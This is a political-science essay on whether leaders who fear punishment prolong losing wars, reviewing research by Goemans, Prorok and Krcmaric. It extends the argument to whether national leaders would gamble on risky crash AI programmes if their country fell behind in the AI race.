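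According to Sudduth, junior officers turn on a culpable leader because they are the ones who die when he fights on. His ministers and senior generals hold back, since they helped make the decision and would inherit the blame if they took his place. A leader who isn't culpable can negotiate more freely, but the negotiations may divide his inner circle, whose members could lose a lot from the terms and are well placed to organise a coup.

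Sudduth and Prorok may both be partly right, because they measure different things. Coup attempts often fail, so two leaders could face the same number of attempts and still meet different fates. Either way, peace is less safe for a successor than the simple version of the argument implies.

A leader might be safer during a foreign war fought at a distance than during a civil war. In a civil war, the rebels live in the same country and may want to remove the leader themselves, and soldiers are already fighting at home. Sudduth cites earlier work in which coup attempts were about 82 per cent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime.

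### Leaders choose their wars

None of these studies was a randomized experiment. Leaders decide which wars to start, and those who would suffer most from a defeat have the strongest reason to avoid wars they might lose. If they chose well, hardly any leader in serious danger of a coup would lose a war, and researchers would see little connection between defeat and irregular removal. Goemans found a strong connection, so leaders can't be very good at avoiding the defeats that would ruin them.

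A subtler problem is that being in danger of losing power may lead a leader to start a war. If leaders who expect a coup are more willing to fight, as Chiozza and Goemans argue, then those who start risky wars were already in more danger than their peers, and some would have lost power even without a war. This would make defeat look more harmful to leaders than it is. Goemans instead expects endangered leaders to pick the wars most likely to help them, which would make his figures overstate the benefit of starting a conflict and understate the effects of its outcome. He says settling the matter would require a model with at least three linked equations, which he did not estimate.

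Idi Amin, who had seized power in Uganda in a coup, shows why it is hard to tell how much losing a war harms a leader. By 1978 the economy was collapsing and Amin was purging his inner circle. After his vice-president was hurt in a suspicious car accident, soldiers loyal to the vice-president revolted. Amin crushed the revolt and sent troops into Tanzania after the survivors. Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where Tanzania had had no troops, and concluded that they were mutineers who had been executed and left there to look like battle casualties. In April 1979 the Tanzanians captured Kampala and Amin went into exile. The data count him as a leader who started a war, lost it and suffered for it, but his own army might well have overthrown him if he had stayed at peace.

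## Whether fear of punishment makes leaders prolong losing wars

Defeat is dangerous for many leaders, but those who fear it may still make peace. If the argument about gambling is right, losing wars should last longer when leaders have more to fear from ending them. Researchers have looked for this pattern in wars between states and in civil wars.

### Why mixed regimes should fight on

The best-known version of the theory, in Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000), depends on distinguishing moderate defeats from disastrous ones. His later estimates leave out this distinction.

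Goemans argues that a democratic leader who isn't winning will want to withdraw quickly to appease the public. A dictator will want to withdraw too, because he can usually repress internal enemies who try to overthrow him after a moderate defeat, but perhaps not after a disaster. The leader of a mixed regime can't rely on repression, so he expects severe punishment even if he settles on moderately bad terms, and a disaster would hardly make his position worse.

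Stopping is therefore worth much more to the dictator than going on and failing, so his break-even probability is high. The two are worth nearly the same to the leader of a mixed regime, who needs only a small chance of success to justify going on. On this account, the most repressive rulers are quite ready to settle, although many people would guess that they are the most willing to gamble.

Goemans also argues that when mixed regimes learn that they will probably lose, they refuse to lower their war aims and sometimes raise them. A government that learns it is weaker than it thought would normally demand less. But if a compromise would get the leader punished, he needs a peace good enough to protect him, and the more his people have lost in the war, the better its terms must be.

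In his statistical test, Goemans distinguished between leaders who stayed in power, leaders who only lost power, and leaders who lost power and were also exiled, imprisoned or killed. He found that only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether they lost moderately or disastrously. Wars that a mixed regime was losing also lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

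This is the best evidence that a losing leader can end up no worse off by fighting on and failing than by stopping, but it applies to only one kind of regime. It is weaker evidence that leaders gamble rather than just delay, because longer wars tend to kill more people whatever the reason they continue. Mixed regimes might also be slow to make peace because their governments are divided and can't agree on terms.

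### Four governments in the First World War

Goemans also studied the decisions of Germany, Russia, Britain and France during the First World War. He thinks their leaders kept fighting for four years because of what they expected to happen to them after losing office, and that the overall risk of losing office can't explain it.

Germany fits his theory best. By the end of 1916 its army had failed to break the French at Verdun, and the British blockade was causing serious hunger. Germany's rulers had led people to expect gains from the war, and many conservatives feared that a peace without gains would strengthen the demand for equal votes in Prussia, where the votes of the rich counted for far more than those of the poor.

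In January 1917 the German navy's leaders promised that sinking merchant ships without warning would force Britain to make peace within about five months. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared this would bring the United States into the war, but he gave way. The United States declared war in April. In March 1918 General Erich Ludendorff launched a huge offensive in France, hoping to win before American troops arrived in strength. It failed, and in November Kaiser Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands.

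Both decisions look like gambles, since they offered some chance of victory and made a worse defeat more likely. But the navy's calculations were much too optimistic, so some of the men who accepted them may have thought they were making a good bet for the country. By March 1918 Russia had also left the war, which gave Ludendorff a reason to hope for victory unrelated to his own fate. Punishment was also uneven. Paul von Hindenburg, who commanded the army with Ludendorff, became president of Germany in 1925, although he could hardly have counted on that in 1917.

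Russia is harder to classify, because the tsar kept most of his power after conceding an elected parliament in 1905. Nicholas II fought on until a revolution forced him from the throne in March 1917, and the Bolsheviks shot him the following year. The Provisional Government that replaced him hadn't started the war, but it kept fighting and ordered an offensive that failed. The Bolsheviks, who had opposed the war from the beginning, overthrew that government and accepted a harsh peace in March 1918. Russia's war therefore continued under leaders who weren't culpable for it, and ended only after leaders who wanted to end it took power.

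Britain and France seem to contradict the idea that democracies withdraw quickly. French soldiers mutinied in 1917 after a disastrous offensive, but Georges Clemenceau became prime minister that November promising to keep fighting. Goemans can answer that neither country expected to lose once the United States had joined them, since he thinks wars continue until both sides know enough about each other's strength to agree on how the fighting would end. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have to judge when a government knew it was losing.

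Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a rival account of democracies. They argue that a leader who depends on many supporters has to provide things that benefit everyone, such as victory, and so puts more effort into winning. On that view, democracies fight longer wars than autocracies, other things being equal. Clemenceau's France seems to fit this account better than the idea that democracies are quick to withdraw. But this theory and Goemans's could both be right if democracies persist while they expect to win and give up sooner when they don't.

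### Leaders who carry the blame

Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) point out in *Solving the Decider's Dilemma* that regime type also can't explain why a war ends in the fourth year rather than the second, because a country's institutions seldom change during a war. Leaders change more often, and some are culpable while others aren't.

Quiroz Flores and colleagues compared 271 cases of a country fighting an interstate war between 1849 and 2003. About 25 per cent of the wars under culpable leaders were still going on after two years, compared with 15 per cent of those under leaders who weren't culpable. The comparison includes countries that were winning and doesn't adjust for the strength of the two sides. The result fits the argument about gambling, but culpable leaders may also fight longer because they are the ones who wanted the war.

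The study is mainly about how a culpable leader who is losing could avoid this gamble. He could dismiss his foreign minister, blame the minister for failing to negotiate a better end to the war, and then concede. Quiroz Flores and colleagues found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when leaders replaced their foreign ministers, even after accounting for the possibility that each event affects the other. Replacing a foreign minister might therefore be a less drastic alternative to another offensive. However, they tested only whether the war ended sooner, not whether the leader escaped punishment. A leader who has already decided on peace may want a new minister to negotiate it, which would produce the same pattern even if he blamed no one.

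Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, found a similar tendency among the governments and rebels she studied. Civil wars were less likely to end while culpable leaders were in charge, and those leaders were less likely to make concessions. Their wars were also more likely to end in either total defeat or major victory.

That last result is the most informative because it distinguishes gambling from delay. Leaders who take large risks should win big or lose big, while those who are only buying time should mostly lose slowly. But any leader who refuses to compromise makes a middling outcome less likely, and he may refuse out of conviction rather than fear of punishment.

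Prorok also examined the civil war in Angola, where Jonas Savimbi led the UNITA rebels. Savimbi signed peace agreements with the government in 1991 and 1994, but both collapsed. Prorok argues that Savimbi's vulnerability to punishment was critical in undermining the attempts to settle. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and UNITA made peace within six weeks.

The timing suggests that Savimbi himself was an obstacle to peace, but it doesn't show that fear was his reason for fighting on. UNITA was already close to defeat when he died, and he had personal ambitions and an income from diamonds to protect. Prorok considers money, mistrust between the two sides and their relative strength as alternative explanations, and a single case can hardly rule out all of them.

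### Pinochet's arrest and the loss of safe exile

Culpable leaders may differ from others in ways that no researcher has measured. For example, they might be more stubborn. One way to address this problem is to find an event that changed what leaders feared without changing the leaders themselves.

Daniel Krcmaric, a political scientist, thinks he has found one. In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, while he was visiting London. No foreign state had previously arrested a former head of state for international crimes. Other rulers responsible for atrocities could no longer assume they would be safe abroad.

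Exile matters because a ruler who gives up power in return for a promise of safety can't be sure his opponents will keep it once they control the army. A refuge abroad puts him out of their reach if the host protects him. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 for a supposedly safe exile in Nigeria. Human-rights groups and Western governments then pressed Nigeria to surrender him, and President George W. Bush refused to meet its president until it did. Nigeria gave Taylor up in 2006, and a court later sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

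*The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014) counts a leader as "culpable" for atrocities if agents of the state deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from one group during his rule, whether or not he started a failing war. Krcmaric compared these leaders with others in each year they held power, using 5,257 observations from 1960 to 1997 and 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. He controlled for the intensity of any armed conflict, attempts to overthrow the government, democracy and closeness to the West.

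Before 1998, leaders who had presided over mass killing were about as likely to go into exile as other leaders. Afterwards they were much less likely to, by a factor of about seven in that early version of the work and about six in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018). For leaders without such a record, the chance of exile hardly changed. Krcmaric also used a statistical procedure to find the year when the rate of exile among leaders responsible for mass killing changed most sharply. The result was 1997, the last full year before the arrest. To check whether the end of the Cold War explained the change, he limited the earlier period to 1989–1997 and again found no difference between the two groups of leaders in those years.

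If rulers who can't flee fight on instead, their civil wars should last longer. Krcmaric studied 362 pairings of a government and a rebel group, 268 from conflicts that began by 1997 and 94 from later ones. In the later period, a conflict was about half as likely to end at any given moment if the leader had presided over mass killing. In the earlier period, it was about a fifth less likely to end, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference.

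There is good evidence that rulers stopped fleeing into exile after the arrest, but only suggestive evidence that they fought longer as a result. Judging by Krcmaric's margins of error, if the arrest had made no difference, a change as large as the one in exile would still appear about one time in forty, and a change as large as the one in the length of wars would appear nearly one time in five.

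Safe exile could also encourage gambling. A ruler who knows he can flee at the last moment has less to fear from one more offensive, and Idi Amin left Uganda only when enemy troops were marching on his capital. Krcmaric's estimates instead link unsafe exile to longer wars, but the two effects may partly cancel out.

Exile hasn't disappeared either. *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, Krcmaric's summary for general readers on OpenGlobalRights, gives Bashar al-Assad of Syria as an example of a ruler who clung to power rather than leave. But Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024. Russia was unlikely to surrender him under Western pressure, so a ruler's willingness to leave may depend on whether he has an ally that would resist such pressure.

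The threat of prosecution also seems to deter atrocities. Krcmaric (2015) found in *The Justice Dilemma* that leaders were about a fifth as likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 as before, and he attributes the drop to their wish to keep exile available. If he is right, leaders who still committed atrocities after 1998 may have been unusually reckless, and their recklessness, rather than fear of punishment, might have prolonged their wars. Krcmaric checked for this problem in his analysis of exile and found little sign of it.

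### Starting a war and continuing one

Fear of losing office may also affect a leader's decision to go to war. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders were more likely to start an international conflict when their risk of irregular removal was high, and less likely when their risk of regular removal was high. This finding doesn't show that an insecure leader would continue a war that was going badly. A leader who fears a coup might start a conflict to get disloyal officers out of the capital, and stop as soon as he felt safer. Another might be secure when he starts a war and become insecure only because he is losing it.

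### Russia's war in Ukraine

Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows how hard it is to tell whether a living ruler is gambling. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2023) note that many commentators had expected him not to invade, since a war would do so much harm to both sides. They attribute the decision to the way repression damages a ruler's judgement.

In one model, a ruler who represses his opponents is less likely to face a challenge, but if he falls, his successors are more likely to repress him. The more he has to lose, the more he cares about loyalty. Competent advisers are dangerous because they can tell when he is weak. Suppose he is vulnerable one year in five. An adviser who can tell which year it is knows when betrayal will work. One who can't would expect betrayal to succeed only a fifth of the time and to bring punishment otherwise, so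 he stays loyal. A ruler who fears punishment therefore chooses advisers who know little, and makes worse decisions.

Fear of punishment plays a large part in this account, but the ruler isn't gambling for resurrection. A gambler knows the odds are poor and accepts them, while Egorov and Sonin's ruler makes a mistake because nobody around him can correct it. Putin also seemed fairly safe in early 2022. His best-known opponent, Alexei Navalny, was in prison, and a constitutional change in 2020 allowed Putin to stay in office until 2036.

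The decision to continue looks more like a gamble. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines in the Kharkiv region. Putin responded by calling up 300,000 reservists and declaring that four Ukrainian regions, none of which his army fully controlled, were part of Russia. Goemans would expect the leader of a mixed regime to raise his aims like this after a setback, although Russia by then was much closer to a personalist dictatorship.

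Later events gave Putin more reason to fear defeat. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest, and in June the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow. Prigozhin had complained that the army was fighting badly, so a disappointing peace might not have satisfied men like him.

Other scholars explain the war without relying on any threat to Putin's hold on power. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that Putin wanted to stop Ukraine from becoming a Western stronghold on Russia's border. A ruler with that aim might keep fighting even if he felt safe at home. Ideology is another possible motive, since Putin published a long essay in July 2021 claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. He may also have believed that Russia could outlast Western support for Ukraine, in which case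 he didn't think he was losing.

In May 2024 Putin replaced Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister who had run the war from the start. He could have blamed Shoigu and then negotiated an end to the war, but he kept fighting. This counts slightly against the idea that he wanted to end the war but feared being blamed for it. Fear of punishment is a plausible reason for Putin to have escalated, but nothing in the public record shows that it was the deciding one.

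### Telling the explanations apart

Every case in this section is hard to interpret for much the same reason. A leader who fights on may fear punishment, but he may also be waiting to learn which side is stronger, distrust any settlement, believe flattering advisers, or care more about the cause than the losses. The table lists what each explanation predicts if circumstances changed. These predictions are inferred from the logic of each explanation.

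| Why the leader fights on | If the battlefield shows clearly that he is losing | If someone without blame replaces him | If he gets a believable offer of personal safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | He continues | Peace becomes more likely | Peace becomes more likely |
| Uncertainty about strength | Peace becomes more likely | Little change | Little change |
| Distrust of the enemy's promises to his country | He continues | Little change, unless the enemy trusts the successor more | Little change |
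| Flattering advisers | Peace comes late, because bad news reaches him slowly | Peace becomes more likely if the advisers go too | Little change at first |
| Ideology | He continues | Depends on the successor's beliefs | Little change |

A change of leader is the easiest of these events to study but not the most informative, because several explanations predict the same outcome. Countries also tend to replace leaders when people are already tired of the war, so peace might have come anyway.

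Offering a ruler personal safety is a better test. Krcmaric's work comes closest to it, though he studied what happened when safety became harder to find. It isn't a clean test, because a ruler who doubts his opponents' promise to spare his life feels both fear and distrust. The two can be separated only by asking who is at risk. If a settlement would leave the country defenceless, safe exile for the ruler won't remove that danger.

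Private letters, diaries and minutes from when the decision was made would help most. They might show whether a leader knew that the odds were poor, and whether he talked about his own fate or only about the country's. They wouldn't settle every case, since people rarely admit that they are sending soldiers to die for their own safety. But a ruler who had accurate reports, expected to lose and refused a safe way out would be poor evidence for the theory, no matter how long he fought.

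### Which insecure leaders

The claim that insecure autocrats escalate failing wars is too broad. It should at least be limited to autocrats who fear irregular removal and its consequences, because leaders who fear only regular removal seem to become more cautious about starting conflicts.

"Autocrats" is also the wrong word for leaders who prolong losing wars because they fear punishment. Goemans expects full dictators to settle, and his evidence of prolonged wars concerns mixed regimes. An ISSF roundtable on a later book by Weeks describes her finding that some kinds of dictatorship behave abroad much as democracies do, though one reviewer, Weisiger, disputed part of her account of military juntas. Prorok's culpable leaders include rebels, who have no regime.

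Researchers have mainly measured how long wars last, which doesn't establish that leaders escalate them, because a war can drag on without anyone taking a new risk. The higher death tolls in Goemans's study and the extreme outcomes in Prorok's suggest that some leaders do take such risks, but neither result shows it directly.

There is reasonable support for the narrower claim that leaders tend to prolong losing wars when they expect severe punishment even for a modest defeat and have no safe way out. Most of the historical patterns fit this claim, but other explanations could partly account for each of them. The evidence makes the mechanism believable in war but is too weak to predict what a particular ruler will do.

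## What a leader loses when the country falls behind in AI

Defeat in war endangers a leader because his people can see that he has lost, and because angry officers or a foreign army may overthrow him. A country doesn't lose territory or soldiers by falling behind in AI, so its leader has a reason to gamble for resurrection only if the lag endangers him personally in some other way, most likely by weakening the economy or reducing the country's prestige.

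### An AI lag and a lost war

In November 1934 Bolivia was losing a war with Paraguay over the Chaco, a dry lowland between them. President Daniel Salamanca travelled to the front to dismiss his commander, but officers surrounded the house where he was staying and made him resign. His successor, José Luis Tejada Sorzano, agreed to a ceasefire in 1935, and the army overthrew him too in 1936. Goemans cites both men as examples of how defeat helps a leader's opponents act together.

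Falling behind in AI would help them much less. Bolivian soldiers and their families knew how far the army had retreated, but most people can't tell whether the best Chinese model is three months or nine months behind the best American one. Leaders sometimes deny military defeats, as Saddam Hussein did when he claimed victory in 1991, but Iraqis could see that his army had left Kuwait. A leader whose country is behind in AI can deny it more convincingly, because different measures of the gap give different results.

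A leader whose country falls behind in AI also has more time than one who loses a war. Plotters have good reason to strike soon after a defeat, while the public is angry and the army is in disarray. A lag in AI can build up over years and shrink with the next model, so the leader's opponents have no obvious moment to act. Even after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, which was about as sudden as such a shock can be, the next American congressional elections were 22 months away.

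Blame for falling behind in AI is also harder to assign than blame for losing a war. A wartime leader usually decided to fight, or at least decided how. But private companies build AI models, and the policies that help or hinder them often span several governments. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead, three successive administrations shaped the present limits on selling advanced chips to China. Executives at leading Chinese developers blame those limits for their shortage of computing power, which lets China's leaders blame the United States if they fall behind. Trump has less of an excuse if America falls behind, since he publicly promised that it would win.

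Losing a war and falling behind in AI differ most in who could punish the leader. Officers turn on a defeated ruler partly because a reorganised army or a harsh peace treaty threatens their own careers, and falling behind in AI brings neither. Voters and party colleagues are the most likely to hold a leader responsible for an AI lag, and they normally act by regular means. If senior Chinese officials removed Xi Jinping over technology policy, they might retire him on a pension, as Soviet officials did with Khrushchev, although that depends on how far Xi's rule has become personalist.

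### How far behind

Observers' estimates of China's lag range from two to nine months. Anthropic says American models are "at least several months" ahead and calls such estimates uncertain.

Graylin and Anthropic also disagree about the trend. Graylin says the gap was once 12 to 14 months and narrowed while the United States tightened its chip controls, so he doubts that the controls work. Anthropic thinks they work well and attributes China's progress to talented researchers, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter controls, so it benefits from describing the American lead as valuable and fragile. Graylin wants narrower controls, and a small gap supports his argument.

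Some of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure the gap in months and others in points. A gap in months is usually the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. A gap in points is the difference between the best models' scores on the same day. If progress speeds up, a country can stay six months behind while the gap in points widens. The best American and Chinese models score 65 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. That 18-point gap is equivalent to a lag of six and a half months if the top score has been rising by nearly three points a month, but only three months if it has been rising by six.

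A country can also be behind on one measure and ahead on another. Anthropic lists four fronts: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy. It considers model quality the most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. Graylin thinks this is already happening. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. He adds that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones.

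A Chinese leader could therefore tell the public that the country was behind, level or ahead, and find credible figures to support each claim. This makes it easier for him to avoid blame, but it also lets his rivals accuse him of losing even when he isn't.

### Whether anyone can finally lose

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares AI to the space race, which it says America won. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that AI has no equivalent of a flag on the Moon. Whichever country is ahead in a given month, both will keep building new systems.

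They also argue that the country in front helps the one behind. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors learned from the model that letting a system reason at length before answering could work on a large scale, so they knew where to direct their effort. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented that three Chinese developers used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

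Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Both technologies depend on factories, huge investment and practical skill, which a rival can't get from a published paper. AI methods spread more easily, but AI also runs on advanced chips, and Anthropic bases its case for a durable lead on those chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

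Anthropic expects this advantage to compound. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better methods. As AI systems do more of the research, they will also help build their successors. Anthropic thinks stricter controls might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Arbel and Tokson answer that returns usually diminish. On the curves that relate computing power to performance, each tenfold increase brings roughly the same improvement. A country with 25 times as much computing power as another, which is the ratio between Nvidia's output and Huawei's in 2026, is about 1.4 of these tenfold steps ahead. If the ratio doubles to 50, the lead grows only to about 1.7 steps.

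Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead in AI might last if self-improvement made capability grow exponentially, but they doubt that it would. Without exponential growth, they expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. If capability did double every six months in both countries, a country six months behind would reach levels of 1, 2, 4 and 8 while the leader reached 2, 4, 8 and 16. The gap in capability would keep growing, but the follower would still reach each level only six months after the leader.

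A lead like this would become permanent only if the country in front used it to stop the other from catching up. Arbel and Tokson think that would take conquest, the destruction of the rival's ability to do research, or a credible threat of annihilation. As Graylin points out, America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The United States didn't use it to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. This is only one case, though, and very capable AI might make sabotage easier than it was in 1949.

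A country may also be slow to use its lead. Graylin cites reports that the American military planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model because approving newer ones took so long. A rival whose best models are six months behind could still have equal or better models in military use.

Even Anthropic, which wants a long lead, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. In the scenario the company hopes for, American developers release powerful new systems in 2028 and China gets comparable ones in 2029 or 2030. That would be a serious setback for a Chinese leader, but he would still be in office and able to reduce the gap.

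The difference matters because a leader who faces a deadline can lose his chance by waiting. In March 1918 Ludendorff had to attack before American troops arrived in strength or give up his best chance of winning. If an AI race has no end, a leader who refuses a reckless programme this year can try a safer one next year. But a leader who is convinced that self-improving AI will decide the race by 2028 may feel as rushed as Ludendorff, even if he is wrong.

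### Slower growth and the risk of a coup

Goemans found that poor economic growth raises a leader's risk of irregular removal. He doesn't state his unit for growth, but his estimate makes sense only if 10 per cent growth is recorded as 0.1, since otherwise one extra percentage point of growth would cut the risk by 94 per cent. On that reading, growth one point lower raises the risk at any given moment by about 2.8 per cent of its usual level.

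This effect is small compared with that of a lost war. A mixed-regime leader who took power irregularly has about a 15 per cent risk of irregular removal in his first year. If growth were five points lower, his risk would rise to about 17 per cent, whereas starting and losing a war would raise it to 37 per cent. Growth would have to be about 38 points lower to raise his risk as much as that war would.

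These figures could understate or overstate the effect of growth, because cause and effect run both ways. Investors may hold back when they expect a coup, so a plot can slow the economy before it removes the leader. Burke (2011), in *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, tried to avoid this problem by studying changes in growth that came from outside a country's politics, using data on 160 countries from 1963 to 2001. These changes came from sources such as movements in the world prices of a country's exports, growth in the countries that bought them, rainfall and temperature. If leaders fall more often after a drop in the price of copper, the plotters are unlikely to have caused the drop.

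Burke found that one percentage point less growth raised a leader's chance of irregular removal in the following year by 0.5 percentage points. The average chance was about 3.6 per cent a year, so the rise was roughly a seventh, about five times the proportional effect in Goemans's estimates. The chance of losing office by any means rose by 1.1 points, against an average of 16 per cent. Both results are imprecise. If growth had no effect on irregular removal, an estimate as large as Burke's would still appear up to one time in ten.

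Starting and losing a war makes irregular removal about 2.9 times as likely. Even on Burke's larger estimate, growth would have to fall by 13 or 14 percentage points in a single year to have the same effect for a leader with the average risk. The American economy shrank by less than 3 per cent in 2009, its worst year of the global financial crisis.

Slower adoption of AI is very unlikely to do that much damage. In 2023 Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI could add nearly 1.5 points a year to productivity growth over ten years. The following year the economist Daron Acemoglu put the entire ten-year gain at less than 1 per cent. Both estimates predate much more capable models, so the true figure could be higher than either. But suppose the Goldman Sachs figure is right, a laggard gets none of the benefit, and missing this growth hurts its leader as much as an ordinary slowdown of the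 same size. Burke's estimates then imply that his yearly risk of irregular removal rises from 3.6 to about 4.4 per cent, and his risk of losing office by any means from 16 to nearly 18 per cent.

A country whose models are six months behind would get the same extra growth half a year late. At 1.5 points a year, that would leave its economy about 0.75 per cent smaller than if it had kept up. AI would have to transform growth before the leader's risk of removal began to resemble the risk after a lost war. If AI added ten points a year to growth and a lagging country got none of them, Burke's estimate would imply that the annual risk of irregular removal rises from 3.6 to 8.6 per cent. This extrapolates far beyond the slowdowns he studied.

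The comparison with an ordinary recession probably overstates the danger to a leader. People in a recession know they have lost jobs and incomes, while those in a country that adopts AI slowly miss gains they have never had. Burke found no sign that a fall in income harms a leader more than an equal slowdown in growth, but his estimates were too uncertain to rule it out.

Research on whole regimes also suggests caution, since Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, found earlier studies almost evenly divided on whether economic crises bring regimes down. Many autocrats have survived severe recessions. Mobutu Sese Seko stayed in power through Congo's recession of 1975 to 1983, and Paul Biya through Cameroon's of 1987 to 1994.

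Krishnarajan describes several steps between a crisis and a regime's collapse. People become unhappy about the economy, then turn against the regime and organise against it, and the regime falls only if it can't resist them. Income from oil or other natural resources helps autocrats survive, and a competent bureaucracy helps democracies. A country that falls behind in AI might never get past the first step, since people would have to feel poorer and connect that with AI.

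However, he also finds that persistent slumps and high inflation destabilise regimes more than sudden shocks or yearly swings in growth. This makes an AI lag look more dangerous, because a country that fell behind and stayed behind would suffer persistent losses. But slower growth isn't a slump, and a competent government could limit the harm by buying or copying foreign AI.

Adopting AI quickly also carries political risks. Graylin cites World Bank data suggesting that AI could affect the jobs of over 60 per cent of workers in the United States and about 40 per cent in China, and he complains that the United States has no plan for workers displaced by AI. Voters are more likely to notice AI, and to blame the government for it, if they lose their jobs to it than if their country has the second-best model. A leader worried about his own position might have more to fear from adopting AI too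 fast than from falling behind.

### Lost prestige

Politicians talk about falling behind in AI as though it would be a national humiliation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that trails China in AI would fall behind everywhere, and Vice President JD Vance has raised the prospect of Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. A leader might take risks to avoid that humiliation even if his job were safe.

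Experiments give some support to this idea. In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon recruited political and military leaders from an executive programme at Harvard and compared them with similar people outside the programme. Both groups made decisions with real money at stake in a story about war and peace. Fear of losing status made people more willing to put more money into a failing effort, though powerful people were less affected.

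This is sunk-cost behaviour rather than gambling for resurrection. It suggests that a leader who fears humiliation might keep funding a failing AI programme, and that his subordinates, who have less power, might be even more reluctant to abandon it. But a leader's own standing differs from his country's. The political scientist Ward notes that people care about the status of groups they identify with, but warns that this may not apply to the status of states. In an H-Diplo roundtable on Renshon's later book, *Fighting for Status*, the political scientist Kathleen Powers also points to his evidence that personality and circumstances influence whether a threat to status leads to escalation.

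Historical research suggests that countries often try to recover lost prestige where success is easier. Joslyn Barnhart, a political scientist, argues that humiliated states tend to assert themselves against weaker ones. France lost a war to Prussia in 1871 and was in no position to fight Germany again, so it sought colonies. In 1881, under Prime Minister Jules Ferry, it took control of Tunisia. Taking Tunisia was a much safer way to look like a great power than trying to retake the provinces France had lost.

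A government behind in AI can similarly claim a success without releasing an untested model. China can point to its industrial robots and its widely used open models, and an American president whose companies fell behind could point to American chips. Because AI progress can be measured in many ways, wounded pride is less likely to lead to the most dangerous kind of racing, unless a leader has tied his reputation to having the best model.

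It is less clear whether leaders lose their jobs when their country loses prestige. In later work with Powers, Renshon found that the American public punishes presidents for incidents that lower the country's status. But a president can lose approval and stay in office until the next election, when voters will also care about prices, jobs and much else. No study seems to have measured how a loss of international status alone affects how long leaders stay in power. That effect would be hard to isolate, because countries usually lose status when they also lose a war or a large part of their economy.

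Spain's defeat by the United States in 1898 combined the two. Spain lost Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines, which were most of what remained of its empire, and Spaniards still call that year's events "the Disaster". Práxedes Mateo Sagasta, who was prime minister throughout the war, left office in March 1899 but returned two years later. He was unusually well protected, because Spain's two main parties took turns in government by arrangement. Still, if a leader can survive a humiliation on that scale, he is unlikely to be ruined because his country's AI models rank poorly.

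Ferry's career shows the danger of the other course. After a military setback in northern Vietnam in March 1885, deputies furious about his colonial policy forced him out. He lost his job over a project meant to restore French prestige after a defeat that had happened under someone else. He too returned to high office, as president of the Senate in 1893. A leader who falls behind in AI could likewise lose office if voters tolerated second place but didn't forgive an accident or a vast waste of money.

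### The break-even probability for a secure leader

The break-even probability is the chance of success above which a leader would prefer to gamble. It equals (S − F) / (V − F), where V is the value to him of success, S the value of refusing the gamble, and F the value of failure. As before, staying in office is worth 10, a safe retirement 4, and a punished exit −10.

Consider a leader whose country is behind in AI but who is otherwise secure. If he carries on cautiously, he has a 90 per cent chance of keeping office and a 10 per cent chance of a safe retirement, so S is 9.4. He could instead order a crash programme that skips safety tests, which would guarantee he kept office if it succeeded. Whether that is a better bet for him depends on what happens to him if it fails.

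| If the crash programme fails | F | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| His position is no worse than before | 9.4 | 0 |
| His chance of keeping office falls to 50 per cent, with a safe retirement otherwise | 7 | 0.8 |
| It causes a catastrophe that ruins him too | −10 | 0.97 |

If failure would leave him no worse off, he should accept any chance of success, just like the war leader who expects punishment either way. But he stands to gain only 0.6, the difference between 9.4 and 10, while that war leader stands to gain 20, so a slight reluctance is enough to stop him. If scruples about the programme or its inconvenience made him 0.3 worse off whatever the outcome, he would need a 50 per cent chance of success, while the war leader would need only 1.5 per cent. If they made him more than 0.6 worse off, he would refuse even a programme that was certain to succeed.

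A leader who is secure in office should refuse a programme with a 75 per cent chance of success if failure would seriously damage his chance of staying there. The worse failure would be for him, the more cautious he becomes. He gambles when failure would do him little harm, and the prospect of losing the race doesn't change that, however terrible losing would be for the country, unless it would also hurt him.

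Small chances of disaster matter too. Suppose a failed programme would usually leave the leader's position unchanged, but one failure in a hundred would cause a catastrophe that ruined him. The value of failure falls only from 9.4 to about 9.2, yet his break-even probability rises from zero to 0.24. If one failure in ten would end that way, the break-even probability is 0.76, so a leader who took such dangers seriously would be reluctant to gamble.

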